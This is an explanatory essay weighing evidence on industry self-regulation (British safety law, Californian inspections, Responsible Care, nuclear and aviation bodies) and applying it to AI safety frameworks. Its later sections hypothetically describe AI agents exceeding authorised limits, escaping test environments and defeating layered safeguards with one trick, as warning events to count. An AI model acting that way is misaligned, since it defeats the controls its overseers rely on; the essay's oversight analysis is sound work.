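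If the rate had kept falling by 3.5 per cent a year, it would have dropped by 80 per cent over the same 45 years. The actual rate ended about 40 per cent below the level that trend would have reached. If the Act caused that difference, it saved many lives, but the old trend alone could account for most of the fall since 1974.

Nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued without the Act. The Robens committee suspected that safety had reached "some sort of plateau". If it had, the Act deserves more credit, but Spence points out that the committee offered almost no analysis to support this suspicion.

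The Act deserves less credit because many dangerous jobs were disappearing anyway. In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Manufacturing, construction and similar industries employed 36 per cent of workers in 1974 and 15 per cent four decades later. University of Warwick research cited by Spence found that the rate of reported non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The change in the jobs people did would alone have cut the rate by about 20 per cent, some 60 per cent of the fall. The rest reflects both safer practice and other causes, such as better machinery.

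The Act applied to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group within it. The nearest substitute is other industrial countries, but the periods in this table differ, so small differences between countries mean little.

| Country | Average yearly fall in fatal injury rate | Average yearly fall in non-fatal injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Germany | 7.2% | 4.4% |
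| Poland | 4.7% | No long series |
| Canada | 4.6% | No long series |
| Spain | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| France | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Japan | 4.2% | No long series |
| United States | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Britain did about as well as most of the other countries on deaths. Poland matched it, even though Poland was under communist rule for the first fourteen years of its figures, which start in 1975. Britain did better than most on non-fatal injuries, and Spence concludes that the Robens system helped improve safety, especially by reducing these injuries.

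His comparison depends on no other country having had a similar system. But Tombs and Whyte note that Robens's proposals became a model for safety law in Canada and several Australian states, so we can learn little from Canada about what would have happened without them.

Britain's death rate is also low by international standards. In 2018 it was about half the European Union average after adjustment for the mix of industries. According to HSE (2026), a new comparison with 35 countries also supports Britain's claim to be one of the safest places to work, though the results are estimates from statistical models. But Britain already compared well when Robens reported, so its position today can't be due entirely to the Act.

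Even the part of the fall that the Act caused isn't clear evidence for self-regulation, because the Act also brought criminal liability for breach of general duties, a unified inspectorate and, later, union safety representatives. The national figures don't show how much of the fall came from these measures and how much from employers regulating themselves.

### The rise of the early 1980s

Between 1981 and 1985, the combined rate of fatal and major injuries reportedly rose by 31 per cent in manufacturing and 45 per cent in construction, which gives critics a counterexample. The duties in the 1974 Act had not changed, so they were evidently not enough on their own to keep recorded injuries falling.

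The cause of the increase is harder to identify. Deaths across all industries rose from 495 in 1981 to 520 in 1982 but had fallen to 471 by 1985, so most of the rise in the combined rate probably came from major injuries. Critics would blame weaker unions and greater pressure to produce, but the increase looks worse because it is measured from 1981, a year of deep recession. The Warwick research found that major injuries become more common when the economy grows, apparently because firms take on new staff.

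Some of the rise may also be due to changes in reporting, because the rules on notifying accidents had just changed. If employers reported half of all major injuries in 1981 and 65 per cent in 1985, for example, the recorded rate would have risen by 30 per cent even if the true rate had stayed the same.

Changes in definition can have a similar effect. When officials widened the count in 1978 to include accidents that earlier laws had not covered, that year's recorded deaths rose from 498 to 621, according to Hansard.

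Underreporting doesn't explain the long fall in injuries, though. Since 2000 an official household survey has asked workers whether they have been hurt. Over the years covered by both sources, injuries fell much faster in the survey than in employers' reports.

The accident figures also leave out disease. HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, around 100 times as many as workplace accidents cause. Many of the victims breathed in asbestos before the Act could have protected them. Spence declined to give an overall judgement on whether the Robens system improved workers' health.

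### Random inspections in California

Testing one part of a safety system is easier than testing the whole. Even then, comparing workplaces that inspectors visited with those they didn't can mislead researchers, because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. Suppose a factory that normally has five injuries a year has nine in a bad year, is inspected, and goes back to five. The inspector seems to have prevented four injuries but may have prevented none. AISP (2014), a summary of a planned trial of federal inspections, warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate for reasons like this.

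California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which largely prevents differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces from distorting the comparison. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26 per cent less, as HealthDay reported. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

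The experiment was not perfectly random. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers chose the comparison workplaces by matching them to the inspected ones. The study is still much better evidence than the British trend.

The effect is modest, about one fewer injury every two years at a workplace with 100 employees and five injuries a year. But it is evidence against leaving safety to employers, because a random inspection would have changed nothing if they had already been taking every worthwhile precaution. The savings also support the defenders' claim that many firms don't know what accidents cost them, since some firms evidently found cheaper ways to work only after an inspector came.

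A second Californian study is more relevant to self-regulation because it concerns a law that makes employers run their own injury prevention programmes. RAND, a research institute, found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate fell after the requirement began. But injuries fell by 20 per cent at workplaces that inspectors had cited for breaking the law's specific provisions, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Inspectors didn't choose these workplaces at random, so part of that fall may be a return to normal after a bad year.

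The researchers thought that many employers either hadn't heard of the requirements or weren't worried about the penalties. Large AI developers know about SB 53, which also requires companies to write and follow a safety plan, but they may not worry about its penalties.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides a test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

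The programme had much in common with an AI safety framework. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't set an amount. Every year, each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

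King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other firms. American law required larger chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined, so the study had the comparison group that Britain lacks. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

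Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, polluted more than expected when it began. Over the next six years they improved slightly more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, comparing each firm before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped members improve.

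The timing of emissions cuts also counts against Responsible Care. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so the total alone would have made the programme look very successful.

One possible, more charitable explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which made them look dirtier by comparison. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them. Emissions are also only part of safety. King and Lenox did not judge firms by their accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one firm.

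Their explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". When every firm subscribes to the same code and nobody checks compliance, outsiders can't distinguish a careful firm from a careless one, and the careless firm gains the most by joining. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect wherever outsiders can see only the published document.

The programme later moved towards third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance.

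### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, so titled because an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all the operators. According to King and Lenox's summary of the book, Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

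They list three conditions that helped: the industry had few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored its peers. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The evidence that INPO improved reactor safety is weaker than the institute's reputation suggests. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so either INPO or the stricter rules could have made reactors safer.

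Frontier AI has few companies, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions. An AI developer that holds back a model may lose many customers to rivals, whereas an electricity company with a local monopoly lost none when it shut a reactor for repairs. And no American regulator can order a developer to shut down a dangerous model based on a report from its competitors.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and apply them to two AI consortia, the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and money to address new risks without overburdening them. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't expect companies to manage these risks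 alone.

Consortia had been key to improving safety in both of the industries chosen. Studying successes can show how voluntary action succeeds, but not how often it fails. Adding the chemical industry would have made the lessons less encouraging.

AI developers could also copy how aviation handles reports of mistakes. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental breaches that they report promptly. This encourages pilots to admit mistakes before anyone is hurt, but it depends on a regulator with the power to penalize them.

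### Ten quiet years

British factories had so many accidents that the figures soon reflected a change in safety. In 1974, chance alone would typically have moved the number of deaths by about 25, so a real fall of 100 would have been clear within a year or two. AI has no comparable official statistics. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on press reports, so their totals depend on what journalists notice. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so researchers cannot measure a fall in their number.

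When catastrophes are rare, a developer's clean record is weak evidence that its safeguards work, because the record would probably be clean even if the safeguards were worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent each year. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is then 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 99 per cent.

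If someone starts out thinking the two levels of risk are equally likely, ten quiet years should raise their probability for the lower one to only about 52 per cent. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent with the confidence scientists usually require would take about 300 quiet years.

Those 300 years would also have to be alike. A British factory in 1975 was much the same as in 1974, but a new AI model may be able to do things the last one could not, so a year without incidents under the old model is weak evidence that the new one is safe. The record is no use for estimating the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to consult it will find that extinction has not happened.

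Critics also can't use a clean record to show that safety frameworks fail, or that the risk is as high as 1 per cent.

### Counting smaller failures

Industries where disasters are rare count the events that could lead to one. Spence observes that accident statistics are the wrong data for major hazards. Offshore oil regulators need figures on warning events such as gas leaks. They would not have seen the danger of a fire like Piper Alpha in ordinary accident figures, since total workplace deaths in the two years before it were among the lowest of the decade.

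Several smaller failures could serve as warning events for AI:

| Measure | What it could indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Times an agent exceeds its authorised limits, per million runs | Whether controls on agents work | The developer must notice |
| Share of expert attempts that get past a model's safeguards | How hard the model is to misuse | Results depend on the experts' skill |
| Intrusions into systems that hold model weights | How secure the weights are | Developers have reasons for secrecy |
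| Required tests that a developer ran late or skipped | Whether it follows its framework | A punctual test may be a bad one |
| Days between an incident and its discovery | How well the developer monitors its models | Incidents that nobody discovers are left out |

Whether escapes have become more frequent depends on the number of runs. If a developer records 10 escapes in a million runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the number of escapes has doubled, but the rate per run has fallen by 80%.

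A rising incident count can also be a good sign, because a developer that starts to search harder for escaped agents will find more of them. It will then look worse than a developer that doesn't search, so penalising concealment would be safer than penalising incidents.

The hardest problem is connecting small failures to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if three safeguards failed in the same run, and each fails once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator could measure each failure rate accurately in a million runs, but if the failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion runs on average.

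An agent that is trying to get past its safeguards may defeat the second with the same trick that defeated the first. Suppose the first safeguard fails once in 1,000 runs, the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, and the third fails one time in ten when both have failed. All three would then fail together once in 100,000 runs, which is 10,000 times as often as if each failed independently once in 1,000 runs. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, so evaluators also have to attack the whole system at once.

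Small failures are common enough to study with an experiment like California's. A hypothetical developer uses 2,000 test environments a year, and 4 per cent of them have a fault that could let an agent reach the real internet. If outside reviewers checked a random half before use and review removed half of the faults, the developer would expect about 20 faults in the checked half and 40 in the unchecked half. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. To protect outsiders, the developer could run every environment on an isolated network and count the attempts to leave it.

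This would show whether outside review prevents one kind of fault, though not whether it prevents catastrophes. It would still be better evidence than any developer's clean record. A comparison between companies, like the one King and Lenox made, would need a law requiring all developers to report the same events in the same way.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Britain has often improved its safety law after a disaster, but this approach fails if nobody can contain or reverse the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and publishes them, the developer can't get every copy back. An engineered disease could keep spreading long after its source was found, and human extinction would be permanent.

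The severity of the possible harm affects how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. If the worst result of self-regulation is a few more broken arms, the government can let companies try it, track injuries and tighten the law if they rise. But if the worst result is permanent, the data may arrive too late to prevent it. An overly strict rule does some harm while it is in force, but a government can repeal it.

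Defenders of faster development can reply that delay also causes irreversible harm. If a model would have helped researchers find a cure two years earlier, the patients who die in those two years cannot be brought back. These deaths count against delay, and may be enough to rule it out for a model that poses no plausible catastrophic risk. With a more dangerous model, researchers can still find the cure after a delay and save later patients, but a large enough catastrophe might leave no researchers to find it.
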